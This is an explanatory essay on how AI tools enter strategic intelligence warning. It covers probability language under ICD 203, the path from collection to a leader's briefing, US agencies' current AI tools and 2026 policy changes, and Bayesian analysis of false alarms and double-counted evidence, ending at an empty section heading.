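# AI in strategic intelligence estimates and warning of adversary intent

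## Strategic warning and how an estimate reaches a leader

Strategic warning is notice that an adversary may be moving towards hostile action, given early enough for leaders to change policy. Providing it is a core duty of any national intelligence service, and people often use "intelligence failure" to mean that no warning came. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) recounts that American agencies began to treat warning as a separate discipline after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) describes the goal as giving policymakers as long as possible to work out a response, whether by deterrence, diplomacy or defence.

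Agencies now use artificial intelligence in parts of this work. A system that helps to write a warning produces all or part of a judgement about what another government may do. That judgement can pass through several offices before it reaches the one person who can order a mobilisation. Whether it moves a crisis towards war or away from it depends a good deal on what those offices do with it.

### Strategic and tactical warning

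During the Cold War, the line between strategic and tactical warning was fairly clear. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) traces it through official American definitions. Strategic warning came before an attack, preferably while the enemy was still preparing, and was the responsibility of intelligence officers. Tactical warning was notice, at any moment between launch and impact, that the enemy had already begun, and was the responsibility of the military. An analyst working on strategic warning may have months to judge what a foreign government will choose to do, while a radar operator with missiles on the screen has minutes to determine whether they are real.

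Usage has loosened since. Some writers distinguish the terms by time, calling warning strategic if it looks six months to two years ahead and tactical if it looks days or weeks ahead. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguished them by subject, using "tactical" for warning of a specific incident and "strategic" for warning of a change in the general level of danger. By that definition, a forecast that an army will cross a particular border next Tuesday is tactical, even though no attack has begun. Proctor would phase out both terms because officials who use them in different senses misunderstand one another. He has a point, but the Cold War sense is still the more useful one for a confrontation between two states. It draws the line at the start of an attack, when a government loses most of its options to deter, bargain, reassure or wait.

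Cynthia Grabo, the Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who wrote the standard handbook on strategic warning, added the condition, which later writers have kept, that a warning exists only once someone has told the policymaker and the policymaker knows they have been warned. A correct judgment in a memo that nobody read does not meet this condition.

### Country A and country B

Suppose countries A and B share a long land border and a history of bad relations. B's army holds a large exercise near the border every autumn. This year B has also called up reservists, moved fuel and field hospitals forward, and cancelled its officers' leave. B's government insists this is only the exercise. A's leaders can call up their own reserves, which is expensive and which B will see, ask B's leaders what is going on, or wait. A's intelligence agencies have to judge whether B is preparing to attack.

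Part of that question concerns capability, which is what B is able to do, such as how many brigades it can put on the border and how far its fuel will carry them. Much of this is physical, so A can photograph and count it. The rest concerns intent, which is what B's leaders have decided to do, or are disposed to do if the chance comes. Intent is much harder to know because it depends on what a few people are thinking, and they may not have made up their minds.

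The reservists, the hospitals and the cancelled leave are indicators. An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if B is preparing an attack than if it is not. An indicator means little without a baseline. If B calls up reservists every autumn, this year's call-up is no evidence of an attack, so the US Defense Department's warning analysts set out what is normal when they develop their indicators. A's agencies then combine the indicators with human reports, intercepted messages, imagery and public information. This is called all-source analysis, and its formal product is an estimate, which is a judgement about something unknown or still to come, with a probability and a level of confidence.

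### Probability and confidence

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, looked back in *Words of Estimative Probability* on an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Soviet leaders might have made a decision that the Americans had no way to learn, or they might not have made a binding decision yet. Kent thought the drafters had a duty in either case to decide how likely the attack was and to find language that gave the reader exactly that judgement.

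Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out the current American rules for expressing likelihood in words. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's eighteen intelligence organisations. Analysts who put a likelihood into words must use one of two matching sets of terms, which correspond to the same percentages.

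| Probability | Term | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Suppose A's agencies follow the same rules, and A's lead analyst puts the chance of an attack in the next two months at 40%. The analyst would call an attack "unlikely". The same word would apply at 22%, so the estimated chance can nearly double without any change in the text, whereas a move from 44% to 46% changes "unlikely" to "roughly even chance". In practice, analysts may not follow the table closely. A former analyst recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage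 of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote or edited used the framework, and proposes replacing its seven bands with four. This is one person's recollection, though it is based on direct experience.

"Unlikely" also shows how estimating and warning can differ. A's leader, reading it as an estimate, learns that B will probably not attack, but a warning officer sees in the same 40% a war that may well happen. Proctor found that one of the most widely shared ideas in the literature is that warning attends to what is possible, while ordinary analysis settles on what is most likely.

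The probability in an estimate describes how likely the event is, and the confidence describes how well supported that judgement is. Confidence depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, and how well the analysts understand the subject. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A's analysts might also put the chance of an attack by B at 50%, but with low confidence, because they have only one intercepted call and don't know whether to believe it. A second intercept might reasonably change their estimate a lot, whereas another toss of the coin should not change the estimate for the coin.

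ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". If A's leader reads "we have low confidence that B will attack", he may well take it to mean that B will not attack, when the analysts meant that their evidence was thin. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the Iraq War and proved badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it. In a 2004 reform law, Congress required evaluations of how agencies express uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

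### From collection to decision

Kritz (2024) divides intelligence work into five stages: planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. The analyst's probability estimate of 40% can change or lose its meaning at any stage.

Some of the damage may be done before the analyst starts work. Months ago, somebody in A decided which parts of B the satellites would photograph and whose telephones A would tap. If nobody picked the rail yard where B is loading shells, the estimate will leave those shells out. Processing then removes some of what was collected. A has more intercepts than its linguists can listen to, so a first sort determines which calls a person hears. A translator then has to choose whether a colonel in B described his men as "ready to leave" or "ready to go in".

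The analyst fills the remaining gaps with assumptions, for instance that B would not start a war before the harvest. Under Directive 203, analysts should clearly separate assumptions from reporting, weigh plausible alternatives, and identify indicators that would change the judgement. They should also explain how a judgement differs from the last one, because earlier estimates are hard to abandon. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush, saw this in the annual estimates of the Soviet Union. The same group wrote them each year, and he thought its members were tempted to make last year's paper look prescient, which could lead them astray over several years (Treverton, *First Callers*, 2013).

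Next comes coordination, in which other agencies review the draft. In Kent's account, a central office drafted from the agencies' written contributions, about twenty specialists worked on the result, and a board oversaw the nearly final text. Suppose A's military intelligence service puts the chance of attack at 65%. If it and the lead analyst compromise on "roughly even chance", which neither believes, A's leader will not learn that they disagreed. American analysts are supposed to tell readers about significant differences of this kind.

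That presumes agencies that work together and analysts who feel free to disagree. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, citing eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI group that combines the agencies' views. Three of the officials also described analysts who avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views. The sources are anonymous and did not name the topics. A CIA spokesperson responded that the agency "participates fully". In a later version of the story, Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, one official added that the CIA had begun to co-author some assessments again.

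Few leaders read a long estimate in full. In the United States, much of the intelligence the president sees comes through the President's Daily Brief, a summary of all-source information and analysis for the president and a few senior officials. ODNI coordinates and delivers the brief, with contributions from the CIA and other agencies, according to the government explainer *What is the PDB?* In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, moved the brief's staff from the CIA to ODNI, as Fox News reported in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard refers alleged intel leakers for prosecution*.

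Treverton describes how the brief was produced in about 1995. The staff met early in the morning the day before delivery. They chose items based on readers' interests, new material from the agency's secret sources, and stories the newspapers were about to make urgent. They canvassed offices for material until late afternoon and sent the draft to the CIA's director and its head of analysis at eight in the evening. Editing continued through the night, and briefers began delivering copies by hand at about six the next morning. William Webster, who directed the CIA under Bush, used to read the draft before bed and try to catch up with the changes on the drive to the White House. Delivery has been electronic since 2014, but somebody still has to choose the items and cut them to length.

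A's estimate could lose a good deal in a night like that. It may not be included at all, since a slow build-up with nothing new since Monday is less likely to be chosen than a fresh intercept. If it is included, its twenty pages are cut to two paragraphs. The directive requires confidence and probability to be stated in separate sentences, so an editor short of space can delete the sentence about confidence without rewriting the rest, and may add a good map instead. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that very polished visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports, and that current standards offer little guidance on this.

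The last change to an estimate happens in conversation. On the Saturday before the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the final item in Bush's brief was the CIA's view that a coup attempt was very likely. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, remembered that Bush asked him whether to take it seriously, and that he said yes and explained why. With a different adviser in the room, the same sentence might have counted for much less. Scowcroft thought that leaders accept facts from intelligence more or less wholesale, trust interpretation somewhat less, and often treat predictions, which would include an estimate of what B will do in the next two months, as one opinion among others. Bush once bet his briefer an ice cream that the CIA had called the Nicaraguan election wrong, and he won.

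Analysts can respond to such scepticism by pushing harder, but they have conflicting instructions about whether to do so. Proctor reports that most writers on warning count a warning as successful only if it convinces leaders to act. But ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment to advocate a policy, and an insistent warning that B is about to attack is hard to distinguish from advice to mobilise. Under the Defense Department handbook's more modest test, a good warning enables a decision, including a decision to do nothing.

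That decision belongs to the leader, who must weigh the estimate against the cost of mobilising, other business and earlier alarms that came to nothing. A leader may also believe a warning and still not act on it. On Davis's reading of the public record, American officials received and believed strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack before 11 September 2001, but did not take protective measures to match. Davis was writing for a CIA centre, and his reading is convenient for the agency, but it distinguishes the failure to warn from the failure to act on a warning, which people often confuse.

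### Classifiers, language models and agents

Three kinds of AI matter along this path. A classifier is software that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. A's analysts could use one to flag satellite images that contain armoured vehicles, or intercepted calls that deserve a linguist's time. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. It can translate B's newspapers, summarise a thousand reports and draft the paragraph that goes to A's leader, choosing between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance" as it does so. An agent is usually a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools. Asked whether B's call-up is normal for the season, an agent might search the archive, query a database of past exercises, find a gap, search again and write up its answer, without anyone looking at the steps in between.

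American agencies already have the first two in service. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* cites the National Security Agency's software for speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, and a CIA platform that uses language models to summarise public information. An analyst may now get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate and for someone to approve the product. During that wait, a colleague might catch an error. Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than a classifier's miscount of tanks, because anyone with the photograph can check the count, while finding an omission means going back through all the original reports.

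## Where intelligence agencies use AI today

Public knowledge of AI in intelligence work comes mostly from American officials describing their own programmes, often to audiences from technology companies. Their accounts are fairly good evidence that a tool exists and of what its users want from it, but poor evidence of how well it works. The CIA's director, its deputy director, its former head of digital innovation and the former head of the satellite imagery agency have described AI tools in public, but the published accounts of their remarks contain no error rates.

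### Intercepts

Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, use its translation and speaker-identification software to sort through millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant fraction, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief that cites no source for the claim. Ewbank (2024), who ran digital innovation at the CIA until early that year, described similar work there in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, writing that the agency uses AI to triage, transcribe and translate material.

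A linguist who doubts a machine translation can replay the call. Ranking errors are harder to catch, because linguists may never listen to calls that the software ranks near the bottom. An agency could estimate how much the software misses by having linguists review a random sample of low-ranked calls. Neither account mentions such a test, by the agencies or anyone else. Testing matters more for warning than for routine reporting, because a government preparing its first attack in twenty years may produce calls unlike any in the software's training data.

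### Imagery

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, owes much of its AI to Project Maven. The Pentagon began Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video and satellite photographs than its staff could look at. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence) describes the version the agency now runs, which detects and identifies objects in images and video. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that analysts start on a new image by running computer vision on it, MeriTalk reported.

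Some products leave NGA without any analyst having handled them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, described them in June 2025 in remarks reported in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Each has a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" and a grid showing whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. Software also fills in the grid. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know when they were looking at a machine's work, so that they could ask further questions. NGA would not release the label.

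He also said that a human may need to double-check the model for targeting, safety of navigation, and warning. The report of his remarks does not mention a rule requiring this check.

NGA is piloting a scheme to accredit its imagery models as reliable, safe and trustworthy. The agency runs the scheme itself, so it is not an external test, though a competent internal test would still be useful. NGA's director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that she would soon release a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

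These systems mostly produce evidence of capability. Software may count sixty armoured vehicles in B's rail yard, but a better vehicle detector won't show why B put them there.

### Public sources and Osiris

Osiris is the CIA's platform for open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from material that anyone can find or buy. The agency's Open Source Enterprise developed it and shares it widely with other American agencies. According to Ewbank, a language model summarizes large volumes of public material, and users can then put questions to a chatbot. The material is itself the output of earlier AI workflows. The model may therefore be summarizing articles that another AI system selected and translated, and a mistranslation would look like any other fact by the time the articles are summarized.

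Ewbank stressed that Osiris "does not produce analytic products". She wrote that it helps specialists get through the volume of material, and that the chatbot can help officers question assumptions or explore alternative scenarios. The distinction between assisting analysis and producing it is reasonable for specialists, who still have to write the assessment and defend it to colleagues.

According to a contributor to The Cipher Brief, platforms such as Osiris have begun to let policymakers query intelligence themselves. If an official in country A asks whether country B is preparing to attack and gets a fluent paragraph back, the official will read it as a judgement, whatever the agency calls it. But that paragraph will not have been coordinated with other agencies, and it will not include any dissent from them.

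In November 2026 American officials disclosed a breach of an open-source analysis system at the CIA and ODNI. The system may or may not have been Osiris. Volz, Pager and Barnes, in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, reported that the intruder had exposed unclassified information, probably including some from other agencies, but had not put classified material at risk. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed the incident and quoted a source who said no other systems were then at risk. These accounts concern stolen or exposed data, but an intruder who could alter the data would threaten warning more directly, because analysts combine open-source material with secret reporting to form their judgements.

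### Drafting and testing judgements

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest public account of AI in analysis on 9 April 2026, at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms to help with basic tasks. They would triage material, flag trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and "help draft key judgments". He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he planned to put coworkers on every analytic platform within two years.

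Ellis said the co-workers would not do analysts' thinking for them. But key judgements are the statements at the front of an assessment, and a busy leader may read nothing else. Whoever drafts one has to choose the word that conveys the probability. If an analyst chooses that word first and leaves only the phrasing to the machine, Ellis is right, but an analyst could also ask for a draft, find it sensible and leave the word unchanged. Which happens will depend on deadlines, habits and how much analysts come to trust the machine.

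Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico report, describes them as projects the agency tested, in areas such as data processing and translation. The count is weak evidence of how much AI has changed analysis, because it includes translation software and may include many abandoned trials.

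His most quoted claim was that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The accounts differ on what this meant. Defense One says only that AI generated the report, so an analyst could have edited it. The Decoder calls the report "fully autonomous", and Semafor's reporter wrote that the CIA produced it "without human involvement". None of the three gives the report's subject, length or readers, or says who chose the question and whether anybody reviewed the answer before it went out. "Intelligence report" can mean a page summarising one source or a finished assessment drawing on many. The CIA's report may also have been a first only for the CIA, since by June 2025 NGA was already sending out products that its director called "100 percent machine-generated".

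AI can also help test conclusions that analysts have already reached. According to The Decoder, the CIA's AI assistants will help verify findings. The agency has also built chatbots that simulate particular foreign leaders for analysts to question. Checking a draft against the written standards is the most mechanical of these tasks and probably the safest to hand over. Software could flag an unlabelled assumption or a sentence that mixes probability with confidence, but it would have much more trouble establishing that a labelled assumption is false. If the same model writes and checks a draft, it may well miss the same problems both times.

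Ellis said that CIA analysts were experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them, according to a contributor to The Cipher Brief. One question still open is how much confidence to assign to a machine-generated finding. A language model can produce the phrase "moderate confidence" without having weighed the sources.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026) told an audience in Washington on 30 June that no approach to new technology is free of risk, and that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said that acquiring a new technology used to take as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security assessment. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and it had made nearly 400 in that time. He did not say how long the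 security assessment now takes. He said people would continue to make the decisions, and Insurance Journal (2026) quotes him as saying at the event that "only people can decide which is the right way to go."

Translation software makes thousands of errors that someone can find and fix within a week, so experimenting and correcting course is a sensible policy for it. That policy suits warning tools less well because wars between states are rare. An agency might use a faulty warning tool for years before an unpredicted attack or an unnecessary mobilisation exposed the fault.

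### The case for going further

Some people in and around the CIA think tools of this kind are only a beginning. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) set out a plan in *Emergent Intelligence*, published in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Rachel Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and her co-authors worked on digital and AI strategy at the agency. The paper carries a disclaimer that their views are not the government's.

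Their complaint is that each stage of intelligence work waits for the one before. The authors think this arrangement, now some eighty years old, cannot keep up with the volume of data. They would have all the stages run at once, in teams of officers and AI systems that share a single pool of data, and they expect to get there in three phases:

1. AI automates repetitive work, while officers oversee it and verify what it produces.
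2. AI becomes a collaborator that combines different kinds of data, and officers guide its hypotheses.
3. AI monitors world events, develops strategies and finds opportunities to influence adversaries, while officers concentrate on oversight and final decisions.

Much of the AI use that officials now describe belongs to the first phase. In the second, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps", but in warning, a gap is itself information. If no satellite photographed B's rail yard this month, A's analysts should have less confidence in their estimate. A system that supplied a plausible number of trains would conceal the reason for doubt, and the paper does not explain how a reader would distinguish synthetic figures from collected ones.

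The third phase gives intelligence a new purpose, to "persistently shape adversary behavior while avoiding direct confrontation". A team would design a subtle intervention, watch how the adversary responded, and adjust. A quiet intervention that persuaded B's leaders to call off an attack would be a very good use of the time a warning gives. But the paper includes no trial or worked case, and it acknowledges that the whole concept relies on substantial advances in AI.

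A serious objection is that this mixes analysis with the kind of advocacy that ODNI's rules forbid. A team that has spent three months on an operation to deter B would be judging its own work, and would have a stake in finding that B is deterred. The operation also makes the evidence harder to interpret. When B moves a brigade, the team has to work out whether B is preparing to attack or reacting to the operation, and the officers responsible for warning may not know the operation exists.

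The CIA has combined analysis with covert action for most of its history, as Grunspan and colleagues could reply. But covert action takes place at the president's direction, as Ewbank notes, whereas Grunspan and colleagues want teams to act within their mission "without needing to escalate decisions". They also promise human oversight and final human decisions, but they leave unclear which decisions go up to the president and which the team makes itself. That would be the first thing to settle for an operation against a nervous, nuclear-armed government.

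Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, also argues for radical change in *Software-Defined Intelligence*. He proposes six forms of what he calls software-defined intelligence, along with investments and policy changes to bring them about. Without change, he warns, the intelligence community could become obsolete before it knows it. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* shares the worry but recommends a more cautious response, which is to reaffirm the core principles of analysis while modernising them. Leaders now get a shrinking share of their information from the agencies, and dozens of defence technology companies are testing AI analysis in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, hoping to sell it to governments. The cautious approach seems the better response to this competition. A company can probably always deliver a quicker answer, so an agency has more to gain from its secret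 sources and its rules on evidence and dissent than from competing on speed.

### The rules since June 2026

The United States had a specific rule on AI-written intelligence for less than two years. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and his administration published a framework with it. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, as the privacy group EPIC recounts in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. One prohibition barred agencies from circulating reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that made this clear to readers, a requirement that NGA's border met.

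President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies this by calling the Biden memorandum outdated and saying it burdened the adoption of AI with ideological mandates. The duty to label ended with the framework. Trump's memorandum contains nothing specific about AI-written intelligence, and EPIC objects that it has no equivalent of the old framework.

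The memorandum does require, in general terms, that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. Agencies may not use AI to "embed ideological bias", which the memorandum does not define but which could apply to a slanted assessment. Officials had 90 days to issue a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, as well as a classified annex, and 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Any of these documents, or an agency's own directives, could contain a new labelling rule that the public might not see.

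The Biden administration sent advanced models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, for voluntary testing. The new approach also brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the supplier's contract, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The agencies can test a model on classified material that a civilian laboratory might never see, but outsiders lose one of the few possible sources of independent findings.

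Directive 203, ODNI's standards for analysis, is separate from the 2024 memorandum and predates it, so the rescission does not affect it. Its rules on probability, assumptions and alternatives apply to the finished product, including any text a machine drafted. But the directive dates from 2015, before language models could write a passable estimate, and an analyst can comply with it fully without telling the reader that a model wrote the first draft.

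### Which models an agency can use

Agencies mostly adapt commercial language models, so a dispute with a supplier can change which tools analysts can use. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to ease restrictions that barred its models from domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated its products a "supply chain risk", and Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic had challenged the move in court by the time Defense One reported on Ellis's speech in April. Ellis did not name the company, but he warned against letting "the whims of a single company" decide how the CIA uses AI. He said the agency was looking to several suppliers.

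The June memorandum turned that preference into policy. Agencies must speed up their access to advanced models from multiple vendors. They must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a model they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a supplier repeatedly acts against the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, though an agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year.

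The clause on modification may be the document's most useful one for warning. Suppose A's analysts use a language model to summarise reporting on B every week, and the summaries become more alarming in October. B may have become more dangerous, or the supplier may have updated the model in September to a version that describes the same kind of evidence in stronger words. Analysts cannot consider the second explanation if they do not know about the update. Switching suppliers creates the same problem, so an agency that switches would be wise to run the old and new models on the same reports for a while before comparing new summaries with earlier ones.

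### Britain, China and Russia

Accounts of AI use in other countries are less detailed. Semafor mentions that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in 2024, but does not describe the tasks. Ewbank writes that AI helps Chinese hacking operations combine data from different sources into a comprehensive intelligence picture, and that Russia's military is developing AI to analyse data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace together. Her paper gives an American view of two adversaries, urges the United States to develop AI faster, and names no Chinese or Russian system. It gives some reason to expect that analysts on both sides of a crisis would work from evidence sorted by AI, but no reason to think that China or Russia uses a language model to draft what its leaders read.

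### How far AI text reaches national estimates

A national estimate is the joint judgement of American intelligence agencies on a major question, such as whether one country will attack another. No official in these accounts has said whether any such estimate contains text from a language model, and the related evidence is mixed and does not settle the question. In 2024, Ewbank said Osiris was not used in analytic products. Less than two years later, Ellis expected AI to help draft key judgements, and NGA had by then given very senior readers products made entirely by machine.

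Even a clear answer about who wrote an estimate might not show how much software shaped it. An analyst might write every word after reading forty reports, half of them machine-translated, that software had picked out of ten thousand. The agency could truthfully call the result human work. NGA's border, which records what a machine did to a single image, has no obvious counterpart for such an estimate.

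## False alarms, missed attacks and the threshold for warning

A's leader has to decide whether a warning is strong enough to act on, no matter who or what drafted it. Suppose A has a warning system, made up of software and analysts, that reviews the evidence on B every week and either raises an alarm or does not.

The system can raise a false alarm, warning of an attack that B was not preparing, or miss an attack by giving no warning. Its hit rate is the share of weeks before an attack in which it raises the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of quiet weeks in which it does. These measures come from signal detection theory, which grew out of work on detecting aircraft by radar. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, urges intelligence agencies to score their predictions with it.

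The share of judgements that turn out right is a much worse measure. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Year after year, worried colleagues told him that war was coming, and each time he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. His share of correct judgements was very high, but the two he got wrong were presumably about the world wars.

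### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the base rate is one week in 1,000 that comes just before an attack by B, or about one attack every nineteen years. The system raises the alarm in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of quiet ones. Over 100,000 weeks, it would flag 90 of the 100 weeks that precede an attack and 4,995 of the 99,900 quiet weeks. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, would be real.

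Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

chance that an alarm is real = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

= (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ [(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.999)] ≈ 0.018

Even if engineers built an excellent detector by cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% and keeping the hit rate at 90%, about eleven out of twelve alarms would still be false.

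An alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of attack from 0.1% to 1.8%. The size of the change is easier to see if the rule is written in odds. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA research in which analysts judged only how much more likely each piece of evidence was if war was imminent than if it was not. A computer multiplied the existing odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. For A's system the ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18, so an alarm turns odds of 1 to 999 into 18 to 999.

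### When an alarm justifies mobilising

Whether A should mobilise on a 1.8% chance of attack depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance of attack, F the cost of mobilising for nothing, and M the extra loss if B attacks while A is unprepared. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M, and mobilising has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Mobilising is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

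p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is an attack probability of 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. After an alarm, the probability of attack is just below this threshold for the system with the 5% false-alarm rate and well above it for the system with the 1% rate. The table shows the total harm over 100,000 weeks, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50.

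| A's policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mobilise | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Mobilise on every alarm, 5% false-alarm rate | 4,995 | 10 | 5,495 |
| Same detector, stricter setting | 999 | 27 | 2,349 |
| Better detector, 1% false-alarm rate | 999 | 10 | 1,499 |

With the 5% system, A would do better to ignore every alarm than to mobilise on every one. A could also set the same detector to sound an alarm only on stronger evidence, but that would lower the hit rate too. If the strength of evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of week, as textbooks usually assume, cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would reduce hits from 90% to about 73%. To get false alarms down to 1% and keep the hit rate at 90%, A would need a detector that is better at telling the two kinds of week apart.

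McClelland suspects that organisations shift their threshold for warning after a public mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but had not judged it hostile. Fourteen months later the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The failure to recognise the attack on the Stark may have made commanders readier to fire, though two incidents aren't enough to establish this.

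The threshold rests on large simplifications. It puts lives, money and territory on one scale, holds the costs constant from one alarm to the next, and assumes that mobilising always prevents the extra loss. It also assumes that B's plans don't change when A mobilises, although B might be deterred or might become alarmed and attack sooner. Finally, it allows A's leader only two choices, although he could instead put regular troops on alert, perhaps at a tenth of the cost of calling up the reserves. If that prevented even a third of the extra loss, the threshold for an alert would be about 0.6%, and a 1.8% chance of attack would justify it.

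The result for the 5% system is also sensitive to the base rate. If one week in 900 preceded an attack, instead of one in 1,000, its alarms would just reach the threshold for mobilising, and nobody knows the base rate precisely enough to distinguish the two.

A leader who insists on near-certainty is also choosing a threshold. Refusing to mobilise below a 95% chance of attack makes sense only if a false alarm does 19 times as much harm as a miss, and few leaders would openly claim that. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to show how dangerous this search for certainty can be.

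### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose A has two indicators, each with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and both are positive this week. If they are independent, each multiplies the odds of attack by 18, so the odds become 324 to 999 and the chance of attack is about 24%. If both rest on the same report, the odds should be multiplied only once, and the chance stays at 1.8%. An analyst who misses the connection will therefore confidently recommend mobilising on evidence that doesn't reach the threshold.

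AI summaries make it easier to mistake one source for several. For example, an informant might say that one of B's divisions has drawn live ammunition. A language model includes this in a daily summary, and an ally's model paraphrases the summary in its own report. A newspaper then prints a leak of the ally's report. When an AI agent searches A's archive for evidence on B, it finds three documents with different dates, wording and publishers, and writes that multiple sources report the ammunition, even though all three documents rely on the same informant, who may be wrong.

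Partial overlap is harder to spot. Two models trained on much the same text may misread an intercept in the same way. Suppose that when one raises a false alarm, the other also does so half the time, while their hits remain independent. A warning from both then raises the chance of attack from 1.8% to about 3%, compared with 24% if their false alarms were independent too.

Between autumn 1974 and June 1976, the CIA's Office of Political Research used Bayes' rule to track the risk of Arab-Israeli hostilities. Its analysts rated each item of evidence separately. According to Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an analyst who thought two items overlapped was supposed to rate only one of them. This rule works as long as analysts can see the overlap, which they can't do if they are working from a summary that omits the identifiers of the original reports.

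Even reports from unconnected sources can add less than they seem to. Zlotnick gives the example of a big power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. The threats and military alerts have already ruled out the possibility that little is happening, so the big power either will invade or is applying heavy pressure short of invasion. Because it would move troops in both cases, the movement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and hardly changes the odds, though in hindsight it looks like an obvious sign.

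B's field hospitals may be evidence of this sort. Once the call-up of reservists has convinced A's analysts that B is at least mounting a serious bluff, they learn little from the hospitals about whether B will go further. A program that multiplied the odds of an attack by 18 for every new indicator would put the probability at 99% after four indicators, even though B might still be bluffing.

### Sensitive warnings and lost attention

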